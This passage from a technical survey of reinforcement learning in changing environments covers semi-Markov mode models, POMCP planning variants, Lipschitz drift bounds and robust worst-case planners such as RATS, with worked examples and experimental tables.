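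A rough calculation explains the exponent 2/3. Exploring for n rounds loses reward in proportion to n. It also leaves an error of about 1/√n in the estimates, which loses about T/√n in reward over the whole run. The two losses balance when n is about T^(2/3).

The bound depends on three assumptions:

- The transition matrix of the regimes is invertible.
- No regime's average rewards are a weighted combination of those of the other regimes, which requires at least as many arms as regimes.
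- Every regime can follow every other, and itself, with positive probability.

The first two rule out the kind of problem that Amiri and Magnússon used in their proof. If the regime is drawn afresh in every round, all rows of the transition matrix are identical, so the matrix has no inverse. If all regimes have the same rewards, the second assumption fails. The third assumption limits errors in the belief. A mistake in the estimated model affects every later update, but Zhou and colleagues prove that the errors stay bounded because the effect of old beliefs fades.

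Earlier work had obtained a better regret rate for learning in POMDPs, about √T, but measured regret against the best policy that uses only the latest observation. Zhou and colleagues point out that the gap in total reward between that policy and the best belief-based one generally grows in proportion to T. An algorithm can therefore have small regret against the weaker policy and still fall short of the best belief-based policy by a constant amount per round, because it ignores earlier observations. Their guarantee assumes that the agent can find the best belief-based policy for any model it estimates, which is computationally demanding.

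## Tasks that last for a random length of time: the semi-Markov model

Dwell times in a hidden-mode MDP are geometric, because the current mode is equally likely to end at every step, however long it has already lasted. If a mode continues with probability p at each step, then, as Chiappa shows in *Explicit-Duration Markov Switching Models* (2014), the probability that it lasts exactly d steps is

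p^(d−1) (1 − p),

because it has to continue d − 1 times and then end. The mean is 1/(1 − p).

Suppose an elevator controller makes one decision per second and a rush hour lasts 7,200 seconds on average. In the model, the probability p that the rush hour ends in any given second must then be 1/7,200. The rush hour therefore has a 1 − (1 − 1/7,200)^720 ≈ 10% chance of ending within 12 minutes and a 14% chance of lasting more than four hours. We can't choose a different p to make such durations less likely, because the average length already determines p.

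The geometric model is also wrong late in a rush hour. If real rush hours last between 1¾ and 2¼ hours, one that has lasted two hours is certain to end within the next 15 minutes. The model gives this a probability of 12%, the same as at the start of the rush hour. A controller that relies on the model has little reason to move cars in advance, and will mostly wait until the calls show that the traffic has changed.

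Geometric dwell times are right when the event that ends a mode is equally likely at any moment. An example might be a quiet spell that lasts until somebody calls an emergency meeting. For rush hours, Hadoux and colleagues question the usual practice of giving the mode a very small chance of changing at each step, since this corrects only the average length.

### Separating what comes next from how long it lasts

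A semi-Markov process describes the order of the modes and their dwell times separately. *Hidden Semi-Markov Models for Fully Functional Time Series* (2026) defines it by a Markov chain that chooses the next mode, never the current one again, and a dwell-time distribution d_i(r) that gives the probability that mode i lasts r steps. The chance that a mode ends at its r-th step, given that it has lasted that long, can rise or fall with r. If this chance does not depend on r, the process is an ordinary Markov chain. *Model-Based Clustering of Longitudinal Functional Data with Hidden Semi-Markov Models* (2026) shows that if mode k ends with probability q_k per step and mode h follows it with probability p*_kh, the ordinary chain stays in k with probability 1 − q_k and moves to h with probability q_k p*_kh.

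Dwell times can also depend on measured outside variables, as in *Environmental Risk Assessment via Nonhomogeneous Hidden Semi-Markov Models with Penalized Vector Auto-Regression* (2025). An elevator model could use the time of day, so that a rush hour that starts late tends to be short. The change remains passive as long as the agent does not influence those variables.

### Two meanings of "semi-Markov"

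In reinforcement learning, "semi-Markov" more often describes actions that take a variable amount of time. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, use it for courses of action that they call options. Opening a door, for example, consists of reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, and the option ends when the door is open. A semi-Markov decision process specifies, for each state and action, the expected discounted reward along the way and the joint distribution of the next state and the time taken. Sutton and colleagues prove that an MDP becomes such a process if the agent chooses only among options and always runs them to the end. Q-learning then needs just one change. If option o took k steps from s to s′ and earned a discounted reward r, the update is

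Q(s,o) ← Q(s,o) + α [ r + γ^k max_o′ Q(s′,o′) − Q(s,o) ].

The rules of the environment stay fixed. An elevator takes longer to reach the lobby from the ninth floor than from the second, but this is true every day. The agent chooses the option and can see how long it took, whereas it neither chooses nor sees the durations when the modes form a semi-Markov process. A problem can be semi-Markov in both senses, as when an elevator makes decisions at irregular intervals while the traffic switches between patterns that last for irregular lengths of time.

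### The hidden-semi-Markov-mode MDP

Hadoux and colleagues put a semi-Markov mode process into the hidden-mode MDP. Two functions take the place of the mode transition probabilities:

- C(m,m′) is the probability that mode m′ follows mode m when m ends.
- q(k|m,m′), which they write as H(m,m′,k), is the probability that m′ then lasts k steps.

The environment keeps a countdown h of the steps left in the current mode after the present one. At each step, the state first changes according to the current mode. If h is above zero, the mode stays the same and h falls by one. If h is zero, the environment draws a new mode m′ from C and a duration k from q, and sets h to k − 1. A mode with duration 3 therefore starts with h = 2 and lasts while h is 2, 1 and 0. Neither C nor q depends on the state or the action, so the change is passive. Unlike the chain in the 2026 definition, C allows the same mode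 to be drawn again, in which case the mode's dwell time is the sum of the durations drawn.

The agent sees only the state, so its belief b(m,h) has to cover every pair of mode and remaining time. After action a takes it from s to s′, the new belief is

b′(m′,h′) = (1/K) [ p_m′(s′|s,a) b(m′,h′+1) + Σ_m p_m(s′|s,a) b(m,0) C(m,m′) q(h′+1|m,m′) ],

where K makes the probabilities sum to one. The two terms correspond to the two ways of having h′ steps left in m′. Either the environment was already in m′ with one more step to go, or some mode m had just run out and the environment drew m′ with a duration of h′ + 1.

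Knowing the dwell times can make the agent much more certain. In the roadworks example, where each of two modes had a 0.9 chance of continuing, the belief could not rise above about 0.86, even after a long run of the same evidence. Suppose instead that each mode lasts exactly ten steps and then switches to the other. There are only 20 possible pairs of mode and remaining time, and each pair determines every later switch. The agent can therefore combine evidence from many cycles and eventually be almost sure of the mode, even on the first step after a switch.

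### What the belief update costs

Let M be the number of modes and L the longest possible duration. Hadoux and colleagues state that the update takes time proportional to ML. But their formula requires about M²L products, because for each of the ML pairs of new mode and remaining time, it sums over all M modes that might have just ended.

The stated amount of computation is correct in an important special case, where a mode's duration depends only on that mode. This is the simplest form in *Hidden semi-Markov models* (Yu, 2010), a survey that classifies these models by what the duration depends on. In the general form, the next mode and its duration both depend on the previous mode and on how long that mode lasted. In the simplest form, q(h′+1|m′) does not depend on m, so it can move outside the sum. Computing the sum once for each new mode takes M² multiplications, and multiplying the results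 by the probability of each duration takes ML more. The total is proportional to ML whenever L is at least as large as M.

For an elevator with three traffic patterns that can each last up to four hours, L is 14,400. Each second, the general sum takes about 130,000 products and the simpler one about 43,000, compared with nine for the hidden-mode MDP. Most of the extra work comes from tracking the remaining time to the second, rather than from letting the duration depend on the previous mode.

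### The same problems, with more modes

Hadoux and colleagues prove that their model is equivalent to the hidden-mode MDP, meaning that any problem one can represent exactly, the other can too. One direction is easy, because a hidden-mode MDP is a case of their model in which every mode lasts one step, so the environment draws a mode from C at every step.

For the other direction, they replace each mode with a row of copies, one for each possible value of the countdown. All the copies have the same rewards and state transitions. When the environment draws mode m′ with duration k, it enters the copy numbered k − 1. It then moves down one copy per step until it reaches copy 0, where it draws again. Each move depends only on the current copy, so the copies form an ordinary Markov chain, even though the time spent in a row can follow any distribution with a maximum duration.

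This conversion turns the elevator's three modes into 43,200. A full table of their transition probabilities has nearly 1.9 billion entries, almost all zero, and a planner that doesn't skip the zeros has to process every entry. If durations have no maximum, the conversion requires infinitely many copies.

Chiappa describes a conversion with fewer modes for cases where dwell times need not match a given distribution exactly. Each mode becomes a row of n copies, and at each step the environment either stays in the current copy or moves on to the next. The mode lasts at least n steps, and its dwell time has a negative binomial distribution. With ten copies that last 720 seconds each on average, a rush hour still averages two hours, but the chance that it ends within 12 minutes falls from 10% to about one in nine million. This conversion gives the elevator 30 modes instead of 43,200. The drawback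 is that the spread of dwell times depends on the number of copies. Ten copies give a standard deviation of about 38 minutes, and reducing that to 12 minutes takes about 100 copies.

### Planning with simulated futures

This model includes the hidden-mode MDP as a special case, so planning exactly in it is at least as hard. Hadoux and colleagues therefore use POMCP (partially observable Monte-Carlo planning), an algorithm by Silver and Veness that plans by simulating possible futures before each decision.

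POMCP stores its belief as a collection of particles, each a complete guess at the hidden situation. A simulation starts by drawing one particle and then plays forward from it. At points that earlier simulations have reached, it chooses the action a with the highest value of

V(τa) + c √( log N(τ) / N(τa) ),

where τ is the history of actions and observations so far, V(τa) is the average reward after taking a at that point, and N counts visits. The second term favours actions that POMCP has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a new point, POMCP adds it to a search tree and finishes the simulation with a simple default policy. After a fixed number of simulations, the agent takes the action with the highest average. It then keeps only the part of the tree that matches what it actually observes next, along with the particles there.

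When no particles match, POMCP has no belief left and picks actions at random. Hadoux and colleagues made two changes to prevent this. In the structure-adapted version, a particle contains only the mode and the remaining time, since the agent can already see the state. The second version also replaces the particles with the exact belief b(m,h), which cannot run out, and draws each simulation's starting point from it.

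They tested all three versions on four kinds of problem, averaging the discounted reward over 1,000 runs. The traffic-light problem was the roadworks example with two modes. In the sailboat problem, a boat crosses a 7×7 grid by setting its sail in one of two directions while the wind switches among four. The elevator problem had three traffic modes, and a version with seven floors and one car had 114,688 states. The random problems had 50 states, 5 actions and up to 20 modes. The percentages in the table are improvements over plain POMCP with the same number of simulations per decision.

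| Problem | Simulations | Plain POMCP | Structure-adapted | Exact beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights | 2,048 | −2.38 | 9.0% | 10.5% |
| Sailboat | 8,192 | 227 | 20.7% | 25.6% |
| Elevator, 7 floors, 1 car | 32 | −10.54 | 6.2% | 6.2% |
| Elevator, 4 floors, 2 cars | 128 | −7.22 | 27.0% | 27.0% |
| Random, 20 modes | 64 | 0.51 | 77.5% | 305.5% |
| Random, 20 modes | 1,024 | 1.66 | 43.6% | 55.3% |

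Exact beliefs helped most when there were many modes and few simulations. On the random problems with 20 modes, the version with exact beliefs earned about 2.07 with 64 simulations, more than plain POMCP earned with 1,024. Exact beliefs also added little computing time. A run with 1,024 simulations took 1.48 seconds, compared with 1.15 for the structure-adapted version. On the elevator problems, exact beliefs gave no improvement over the structure-adapted version.

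None of the versions was close to optimal with few simulations. On the sailboat problem with 32 simulations, exact beliefs raised the reward by 92% over plain POMCP, but a policy computed in advance for an hour by a different solver raised it by 362%. With 8,192 simulations, the gains were 26% and 34%.

These results compare ways of planning in a semi-Markov model. They don't show how much the semi-Markov model itself helps, because all three versions knew the true dwell-time distributions and Hadoux and colleagues did not run a planner that assumed geometric ones. The durations were also short. Each was drawn from a truncated normal distribution with a mean between 1 and 5 steps, whereas the model was motivated by rush hours that last thousands of steps. At that length, the exact belief has thousands of times more entries to update, and the difference between ML and M²L starts to matter.

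### Learning how long modes last

The largest limitation is that the agent has to know C, q and the rules of every mode from the start. Hadoux and colleagues leave for future work the problem of learning how the modes switch.

The model has few parameters to learn. For the roadworks problem with three modes, the hidden-mode MDP had 393 parameters, and allowing dwell times of up to ten steps adds 3² × 10 = 90. As a general POMDP, the same problem has 240 hidden states and 240² × 2 = 115,200 transition probabilities. But dwell times take a long time to learn, because each visit to a mode provides only one example. An elevator controller that makes 3,600 decisions an hour goes through about 250 morning rush hours a year. That is too few examples to estimate a separate probability for each of thousands of possible dwell times, so the learning algorithm would have to assume a simple shape for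 the distribution.

Statisticians have methods for learning dwell times when no agent is making decisions. Yu describes a forward-backward algorithm, similar to the one in Baum-Welch, that computes the probability that each mode occupied each stretch of the data and uses these probabilities to estimate the modes' average durations. Johnson and Willsky (2013), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Hidden Semi-Markov Models*, learn durations that need not be geometric, and they do not fix the number of modes in advance. Canonaco, Restelli and Roveri object that the hidden-mode MDP does fix this number, which is rarely known in practice. Johnson and Willsky's approach would remove that restriction. *Learning and selection of dynamic Bayesian networks for online non-stationary process* learns the modes and their semi-Markov switching as the data arrive, and tests this on simulated data.

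Other methods do choose actions, but were built for different problems. In Hadoux, Beynier and Weng's *Sequential Decision-Making under Non-stationary Environments via Sequential Change-point Detection*, the agent monitors for signs that the environment has switched modes. *Bayes Adaptive Semi Markov Decision Processes* (2023) learns how long transitions take in semi-Markov decision processes, the other sense of the term. The closest is *Learning in POMDPs with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Katt, Oliehoek and Amato, 2017), which presents a version of POMCP that learns the model of a POMDP while acting in it. This method applies in principle because the hidden-semi-Markov-mode MDP is a POMDP. Unless modified, however, it would have to learn from experience that the countdown falls by one at each step and that actions do not affect the mode.

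The regret bound for regime-switching bandits does not carry over either, even though the conversion to a larger set of modes is exact. The bound's assumptions rule out two properties of a row of copies: each copy except the last has only one possible successor, and all the copies have the same average rewards.

### When the task changes only between episodes

In many problems, the agent's experience comes in episodes of H steps, and the task can change only when a new episode begins. This is a special case of the semi-Markov model in which every duration is H steps. After each episode, the next mode is drawn from C and may be the same as before. The agent can count its steps, so it knows the remaining time, and only the mode is hidden. Within an episode, the agent only has to reweight its belief in the M modes after each transition, and it has to account for a possible switch only once per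 episode.

Planning also becomes simpler if the change is passive and the starting state of each episode does not depend on the agent, because nothing the agent does in one episode then alters the next. An agent that knows the current task can plan for the current episode alone, but one that is still learning cannot treat episodes as separate, because what it learns in one may help in another. Khetarpal and colleagues describe a taxi-driving agent that updates its policy only for the current traffic. During a long morning rush, it overwrites what it had learned about evenings. They suggest that the agent instead weight its updates by how often it expects each kind of traffic in future.

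Much of the theory of learning under change uses episodes. *DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026), for example, studies episodic problems in which the rewards and transitions change at unknown times. Counting dwell times in episodes also makes the semi-Markov model far smaller. If an elevator's episodes last an hour, a traffic pattern of up to four hours has only four possible durations, and the belief covers 12 pairs of mode and remaining time instead of 43,200. Geometric dwell times would still fit poorly, because if rush hours lasted two episodes on average, half of them would end after the first. But real traffic can change in the middle of an episode, and a model that counts in episodes may then be wrong for most of an hour.

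## Slow change and Lipschitz bounds

Semi-Markov models suit traffic that stays the same for a while and then changes suddenly. Other changes are gradual, such as a motor wearing out or a company on the eighth floor hiring a few people every month. The same task may never return, so the agent can't learn a solution to each one and reuse it, but last week's experience is still a good guide to this week. A Lipschitz bound formalizes this by limiting how fast the rewards and transition probabilities can change.

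### Measuring how fast a task changes

For rewards, the bound requires that for every state, every action and any two times t and t′,

|rₜ(s,a) − rₜ′(s,a)| ≤ L_r |t − t′|.

For transitions, it requires that

d( pₜ(·|s,a), pₜ′(·|s,a) ) ≤ L_p |t − t′|,

where d is some distance between probability distributions. The choice of d matters. The L1 distance adds up the absolute changes in the probabilities of all next states, and total variation is half of that. The 1-Wasserstein distance also takes account of how far apart the states are. It is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work means the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves.

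Suppose the next elevator call comes from the second floor with probability 0.1, and those calls then shift to another floor. The L1 distance is 0.2 whether they shift to the third floor or the ninth. The Wasserstein distance, measured in floors, is 0.1 for the third floor and 0.7 for the ninth.

Lecarpentier and Rachelson (2019), in *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, choose the Wasserstein distance for this reason. They add that the Kullback-Leibler divergence, another common measure, is infinite when two distributions have no outcomes in common. A reviewer objected in the paper's published NeurIPS reviews (2019) that total variation may suit discrete states better. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, use the L1 distance.

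These two papers also differ on when the task can change. Lecarpentier and Rachelson let it change at every step of a single continuing run, so the agent has to allow for changes while it carries out its plan. Chandak and colleagues let it change only between episodes, so each episode is an ordinary MDP and the agent's only problem is that its knowledge may be out of date. Limits per step and limits per episode are easy to confuse. If an elevator episode lasts an hour and has 3,600 steps, a limit of 0.001 per episode amounts to less than 0.0000003 per step.

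### How far a policy's value can drift

Suppose that from one episode to the next, each transition distribution moves by at most ε_P in L1 distance and each expected reward by at most ε_R. Suppose also that no reward exceeds R_max in absolute value, so no policy's value can exceed R_max/(1−γ). These assumptions bound how much the value of a fixed policy can change between episodes.

Let D be the largest change in its value over all starting states. It has three parts:

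- The immediate reward changes by at most ε_R.
- The probabilities of the next states change by at most ε_P in total, and the value of each next state is at most R_max/(1−γ). After discounting, this contributes at most γε_P R_max/(1−γ).
- From the next state onwards, the value can again differ by at most D, which discounting reduces to γD.

So D ≤ ε_R + γε_P R_max/(1−γ) + γD. Solving for D gives the bound that Chandak and colleagues prove by a different route:

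D ≤ L = γR_max ε_P/(1−γ)² + ε_R/(1−γ).

Over k episodes, the changes add up to at most kL.

Suppose R_max = 1, ε_P = 0.001 and rewards are fixed over time, with values between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, L is 0.09 and the maximum value is 10, so the bound rules nothing out after about 111 episodes. With γ = 0.99, L is 9.9 and the maximum value is 100, so this happens after about 10 episodes. These counts are somewhat low because L allows for rewards as low as −1. If rewards can't be negative, the transition term can be halved, and the bound remains informative for about 222 and 20 episodes. The counts are also 222 and 20 if rewards do go down to −1, because L stays the same but the range of possible values doubles.

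Chandak and colleagues conclude that a policy's performance can still fluctuate wildly when limits are placed on how fast the task changes, unless those limits are so tight that the task is practically stationary. They therefore assume directly that each policy's performance follows a smooth trend, which they can forecast.

### Whether the bound is too pessimistic

Chandak and colleagues give an example in which the bound holds with equality, but the example uses γ = 0. The transition term is then zero, so the example shows only that the reward term is tight.

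Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, settle the matter for transitions. The simulation lemma is a standard result about how much a policy's value can differ between two similar MDPs, and researchers normally use it to study errors in a learned model. It applies equally well to the same task at two different times. For rewards between 0 and 1 that stay fixed, Lobel and Parr prove that the largest possible difference is

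1/(1−γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1−ε/2)),

where ε is the L1 distance between the transition distributions.

Their worst case is easy to picture as an elevator that earns 1 per step while it works and 0 forever once it breaks down. At first it never breaks down. After each episode, the chance of a breakdown per step rises by 0.0005, which is an L1 change of 0.001. With γ = 0.99, its value falls as follows:

| Episodes of drift | Value | Actual loss | Loss allowed by kL |
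|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 95.3 | 4.7 | 9.9 |
| 10 | 66.9 | 33.1 | 99 |
| 20 | 50.3 | 49.7 | 198 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 83.2 | 990 |

The bound is roughly right for one episode. If a broken elevator gave a reward of −1 per step instead of 0, the loss after the first episode would be 9.4, almost all of L. Tiny changes in probability can therefore cause a large loss when the agent gives weight to distant rewards. Over many episodes, though, kL is far too large. Its derivation counts the full change in probability again at every step, as if an elevator that had already broken down could break down again. The bound by Lobel and Parr avoids this double counting and never exceeds the largest possible value.

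Drift within an episode is worse, because a plan based on the current rules becomes less accurate with every step it looks ahead. If the transitions move by ε_P per step, the model is wrong by up to iε_P after i steps. Adding up the discounted errors gives a bound of γ²R_max ε_P/(1−γ)³, which has one more factor of 1/(1−γ) than before. For γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, the maximum value is 100, and a drift of one millionth per step allows an error of about 1. A drift of 0.001 per step raises the bound to about 980, which is useless because it exceeds the maximum value.

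### Why the choice of distance matters

Lecarpentier and Rachelson state a much smaller bound for the Wasserstein distance. They claim that if rewards are fixed, a policy's value differs by at most L_p/(1−γ) between two versions of the task one time unit apart.

The elevator that breaks down is a counterexample. If the working and broken states are a distance of 1 apart, the first change moves the transition distribution by 0.0005. The claimed limit is then 0.0005/0.01 = 0.05, but the value falls by 4.7. The proof wrongly assumes that any bounded value function changes by at most 1 per unit of distance between states, whereas in this example it changes by 100.

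*Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates* (2026) includes the missing condition, that values change by at most C per unit of distance between states. For example, this holds with C = ℓ/(1−γκ) if rewards change by at most ℓ per unit of distance, two states a distance x apart lead to next-state distributions at most κx apart, and γκ < 1. With fixed rewards, the drift in value is then at most γC L_p/(1−γ).

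For the elevator, κ is 1 because a broken elevator stays broken, so C is 100 and the bound is 4.95. If differences between states halved at every step, C would be about 2 and the bound about 0.1. A limit on Wasserstein drift therefore constrains value only weakly unless neighbouring states have similar prospects. This condition may hold for a glider's position in the air, but it fails for a walker at the edge of a cliff, where one step can lead to a fall.

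### What a learner gains from slow change

The value bounds also limit how much an agent can lose by keeping an old policy. If a policy was optimal k episodes ago, its value per episode is now at most 2kL below that of the current best policy, because its own value may have fallen by up to kL and another policy's may have risen by up to kL.

The best action can change abruptly even when the task changes slowly. Suppose parking an elevator in the lobby slowly becomes less useful until parking it halfway up is better. The optimal policy switches on a single day, but an agent that switches a day late loses almost nothing. *Tracking Drift* (2026) studies policies that avoid this jump by choosing actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q/μ), where Q is the value of an action and μ controls how random the choice is. In any state, the L1 distance between the old and new action probabilities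 is then at most 1/μ times the change in Q. A more random policy changes more smoothly but takes worse actions more often.

Ordinary learning algorithms can follow slow change if they give enough weight to recent data. According to Lecarpentier and Rachelson, Szita and colleagues found that Q-learning can reach near-optimal policies when the total variation between successive transition functions is small.

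Drift limits how well any such method can do. Suppose an action's average reward drifts by at most 0.001 per episode and individual rewards have a standard deviation of 1. An average over the last 100 episodes has a sampling error of about 0.1 and may be out of date by up to 0.1. A shorter window increases the sampling error, and a longer one includes more outdated rewards. In general, for a drift of ε per episode, the best window leaves an error of about ε^(1/3), however long the agent runs. The loss per episode can therefore be small but doesn't shrink towards zero, so dynamic regret generally grows in proportion to T. To do better, we also need a limit on the total change over the run.

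Pettet, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decision Making in Non-Stationary Environments with Policy-Augmented Search*, assume that the transition probabilities have changed by at most η in L1 distance since the agent was trained, but they don't limit how quickly the change happened. They prove that the optimal value of each action has changed by at most γηR_max/(1−γ)², a bound they call "admittedly loose".

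One of the test problems is Frozen Lake, in which an agent crosses a grid of ice without falling into holes. If the agent at first always moves in the direction it chooses, and later moves in that direction or to either side, with probability 1/3 for each of the three, then η = 4/3. With γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1, the bound is 120, although no value can exceed 10.

Their algorithm combines the old action values with new ones, which it computes by running Monte Carlo tree search (the method behind POMCP) in an up-to-date model. It chooses the action with the highest value of αQ_old + (1−α)Q_search, where α is between 0 and 1. With the same computing budget, this led to better decisions than tree search alone. Old values can evidently be useful even when the theoretical bound is far too large to explain why.

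### Planning for the worst reachable future

Lecarpentier and Rachelson consider an agent that knows the current rewards and transitions exactly but not how they will change. They call this current model a snapshot. An agent could plan as if the snapshot would last forever, but it might then start across a bridge that becomes slippery before it reaches the other side. Their algorithm, Risk-Averse Tree-Search (RATS), plans for the worst changes that the Lipschitz bound allows. At each decision, it works as follows:

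1. It takes the snapshot at the current time t₀.
2. For each later time t, it considers every transition distribution within a Wasserstein distance of L_p(t − t₀) of the snapshot, and every expected reward within L_R(t − t₀), where L_R = L_p + L_r.
3. It builds a tree of possible futures that alternates between the agent's actions and their outcomes.
4. Working back from the ends of the tree, it gives each action the lowest value that the permitted rewards and transitions allow, and each state the value of its best action.
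5. It takes the best action at the root, observes the next state, obtains a new snapshot and starts again.

The calculation in step 4 is

V(s,t) = max over a of min over (p,R) of { R(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) V(s′,t+1) }.

This is minimax search, a method for playing games like chess, with the environment as the opponent.

Step 2 is a simplification. The Lipschitz bound requires each version of the task to be close to the one before it, but RATS only checks that each is close enough to the snapshot. It may therefore consider a future in which the rules are at one extreme after five steps and at the opposite extreme after six. The futures RATS considers include every future that the Lipschitz bound allows, so the simplified worst case can't be better than the true one. If RATS solves the simplified problem exactly, the value at the root is a lower bound on the agent's expected reward, though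 it may be much lower than necessary.

The formula that Lecarpentier and Rachelson use to find the worst transitions does not always preserve this floor, because it can greatly overestimate the worst-case value. It moves probability towards the single worst next state, as far as the distance limit allows. Suppose an action always leads to a cell worth 0.5, with a hole worth −0.9 one cell away from it and another worth −1 ten cells away. If the limit is 1, the true worst case moves all the probability into the nearby hole, for a value of −0.9. The formula moves a tenth of the probability to the distant hole, for a value of 0.35.

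The tree also has finite depth, so the planner must estimate the values at its leaves. Lecarpentier and Rachelson prove that if these estimates are wrong by at most δ, the value at the root is wrong by at most γ^d δ, where d is the depth of the tree. With γ = 0.9, rewards between −1 and 1, and every leaf value estimated as zero, the root value of a tree of depth 6 can be wrong by as much as 5.3. Keeping the error within 1 requires a depth of 22.

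Deep trees are expensive. The computation over B decisions is of the order of

B · S^1.5 · A · (SA)^d,

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, so each extra level multiplies the work by SA. Even if only three next states are possible after each of four actions, a tree of depth 6 has 12⁶, or about three million, endpoints.

### The bridge experiment

Lecarpentier and Rachelson tested RATS on a small grid. The agent starts between two goals, each with a reward of 1, and has to cross a bridge to reach either one. Falling into a hole beside a bridge gives a reward of −1 and ends the episode. The right-hand goal is closer, so discounting makes it more attractive. Moves are reliable at first, but the bridges can become slippery. A parameter ε controls how much each bridge is affected. Only the left bridge becomes slippery at ε = 0, only the right at ε = 1, and both equally at ε =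 0.5.

They compared RATS with a planner that assumes the snapshot will last and another that knows the true future. RATS always set off to the left and the snapshot planner to the right. The table shows the average return, with the average over the worst 5% of episodes in brackets, from Lecarpentier and Rachelson:

| ε | RATS | Snapshot planner | Planner that knows the future |
|---|---|---|---|
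| 0 | −0.03 (−0.81) | 0.48 (−0.90) | 0.47 (−0.90) |
| 0.5 | −0.03 (−0.81) | −0.46 (−0.90) | −0.08 (−0.81) |
| 1 | 0.67 (0.10) | −0.78 (−0.90) | 0.66 (−0.03) |

Being cautious lowered RATS's score by about half a point when the left bridge deteriorated and raised it by almost one and a half points when the right one did. RATS also did at least as well as both other planners on average in the worst 5% of episodes. However, the experiment used only 96 episodes, so that average covers only about five.

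The tree had a depth of 6, enough to reach the end of every episode, so RATS did not need to estimate values at the tree's endpoints. But the experiment hardly tests the benefit of slow change, because with L_p = 1 all the probability can move by one cell in a single time step. A reviewer noted more generally that the Lipschitz constant has to be quite small for the set of possible futures to exclude much.

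### Whether worst-case planning is too cautious

Passive change happens independently of the agent, but the minimax tree chooses the worst transitions separately for each state and action. It therefore plans as if the change were active and always directed against the agent.

Suppose exactly one of two bridges will collapse, and nothing the agent does affects which. Crossing safely gives a reward of 1, falling gives −1, and staying put gives −0.5. When evaluating each bridge, a worst-case planner assumes that bridge will collapse, so it values both at −1 and stays put. An agent that picked a bridge by tossing a coin would average 0.

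Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Act as You Learn*, object that RATS is cautious everywhere, even in places the agent knows well. They also doubt that an agent would know the current rules exactly. In their setting, the task changes suddenly and the agent learns that a change has happened, but not what it was. Their algorithm, ADA-MCTS, uses a neural network to estimate the new transitions and how uncertain those estimates are. Where the uncertainty is high, it plans for the worst possible next state. Once the uncertainty falls far enough, it uses the estimated probabilities.

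They tested it on Frozen Lake, a similar cliff-walking problem and a harder version of the bridge. In the first two, the agent originally moved in its intended direction with probability 0.7, and the researchers then changed this probability to p. These are the average discounted rewards on Frozen Lake:

| New p | Ordinary tree search, new rules known | RATS, new rules known | RATS, old rules | ADA-MCTS, learning the new rules |
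|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.88 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| 0.6 | −0.50 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.78 |

Caution helped a lot on very slippery ice and hurt when the ice was safe. At p = 1, where the agent never slips, RATS with the old rules earned no reward. Across all three problems, ADA-MCTS beat RATS in 16 of 18 settings, even when RATS knew the new rules. Both exceptions were at p = 1, though Luo and colleagues count only one. ADA-MCTS was also faster, taking 4 to 7 seconds per decision compared with 20 to 25 for RATS.

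The comparison isn't entirely fair to RATS. Luo and colleagues limited its trees to a depth of 3 because deeper ones took hours per decision. The rules also changed only once, so RATS planned for further changes that never came. In a task that keeps drifting, what the agent has learned becomes outdated, and some of the caution is justified. Lecarpentier and Rachelson defend worst-case planning for uses such as safety certification, where a guaranteed minimum can matter more than the average.

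### Worst cases that can only change slowly

Another way to reduce unnecessary caution is to restrict the imagined opponent. RATS belongs to a family of methods for robust MDPs, in which the transition probabilities can be anything within a given set and the agent maximizes its reward in the worst case. Most of this work assumes the opponent can choose the probabilities independently for every state and action. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a pendulum whose mass and length are uncertain. Under the usual assumption, the pendulum could be heavy at one moment and light at the next, and a policy that prepares for this will be too cautious.

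They describe the task by a few parameters ψ, such as mass and length, and let them move by at most L per step:

‖ψ_{t+1} − ψₜ‖ ≤ L.

The same parameters apply to every state and action, so the opponent can't choose a different pendulum for each. At each step, it chooses a change b of size at most L, and ψ becomes ψ + b. The worst-case value then satisfies

V(s,ψ) = max over π of min over b of E[ r(s,a) + γV(s′,ψ+b) ],

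where s′ follows the transition probabilities for ψ + b. RATS measures every future task against the snapshot, whereas here each task has to be close to the one immediately before it. Zouitine and colleagues prove that repeatedly applying this equation converges to a single solution if the agent can observe ψ. If it can't, there may be no best policy that depends only on the current state.

The experiments compared three kinds of agent. Oracle-TC observes ψ, Stacked-TC sees the previous state and action as clues to ψ, and plain TC sees only the current state. The agents were tested on five simulated walking and running robots, each with three uncertain parameters scaled to between 0 and 1. With L = 0.001, a parameter takes at least 1,000 steps to cross its range.

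The scores below are averages over the five robots. A score of 0 matches an agent trained without variation, and 1 matches M2TD3, a robust method whose opponent can change the parameters abruptly. The TC agents use M2TD3 but limit how fast the opponent can change the parameters. Domain randomization trains on randomly chosen parameters with no opponent.

| Method | Worst slow change | Worst fixed parameters | Average over fixed parameters |
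|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle-TC | 3.07 | 0.39 | 3.12 |
| Stacked-TC | 2.10 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| Plain TC | 2.90 | 1.02 | 2.91 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| M2TD3 that observes ψ | 1.39 | 1.31 | 1.40 |
| Domain randomization | 1.47 | 0.52 | 1.68 |

Limiting the opponent's speed during training clearly helped against slow change. Observing the parameters explains little of the improvement, since plain TC did almost as well as Oracle-TC, and M2TD3 gained only 0.39 from observing them. Domain randomization also beat M2TD3 against slow change, so training against an unrealistically fast opponent was worse than training without one. The advantage of limiting the opponent's speed mostly disappeared in the worst case over fixed parameters, where plain TC only matched M2TD3 and the other two TC agents did worse.

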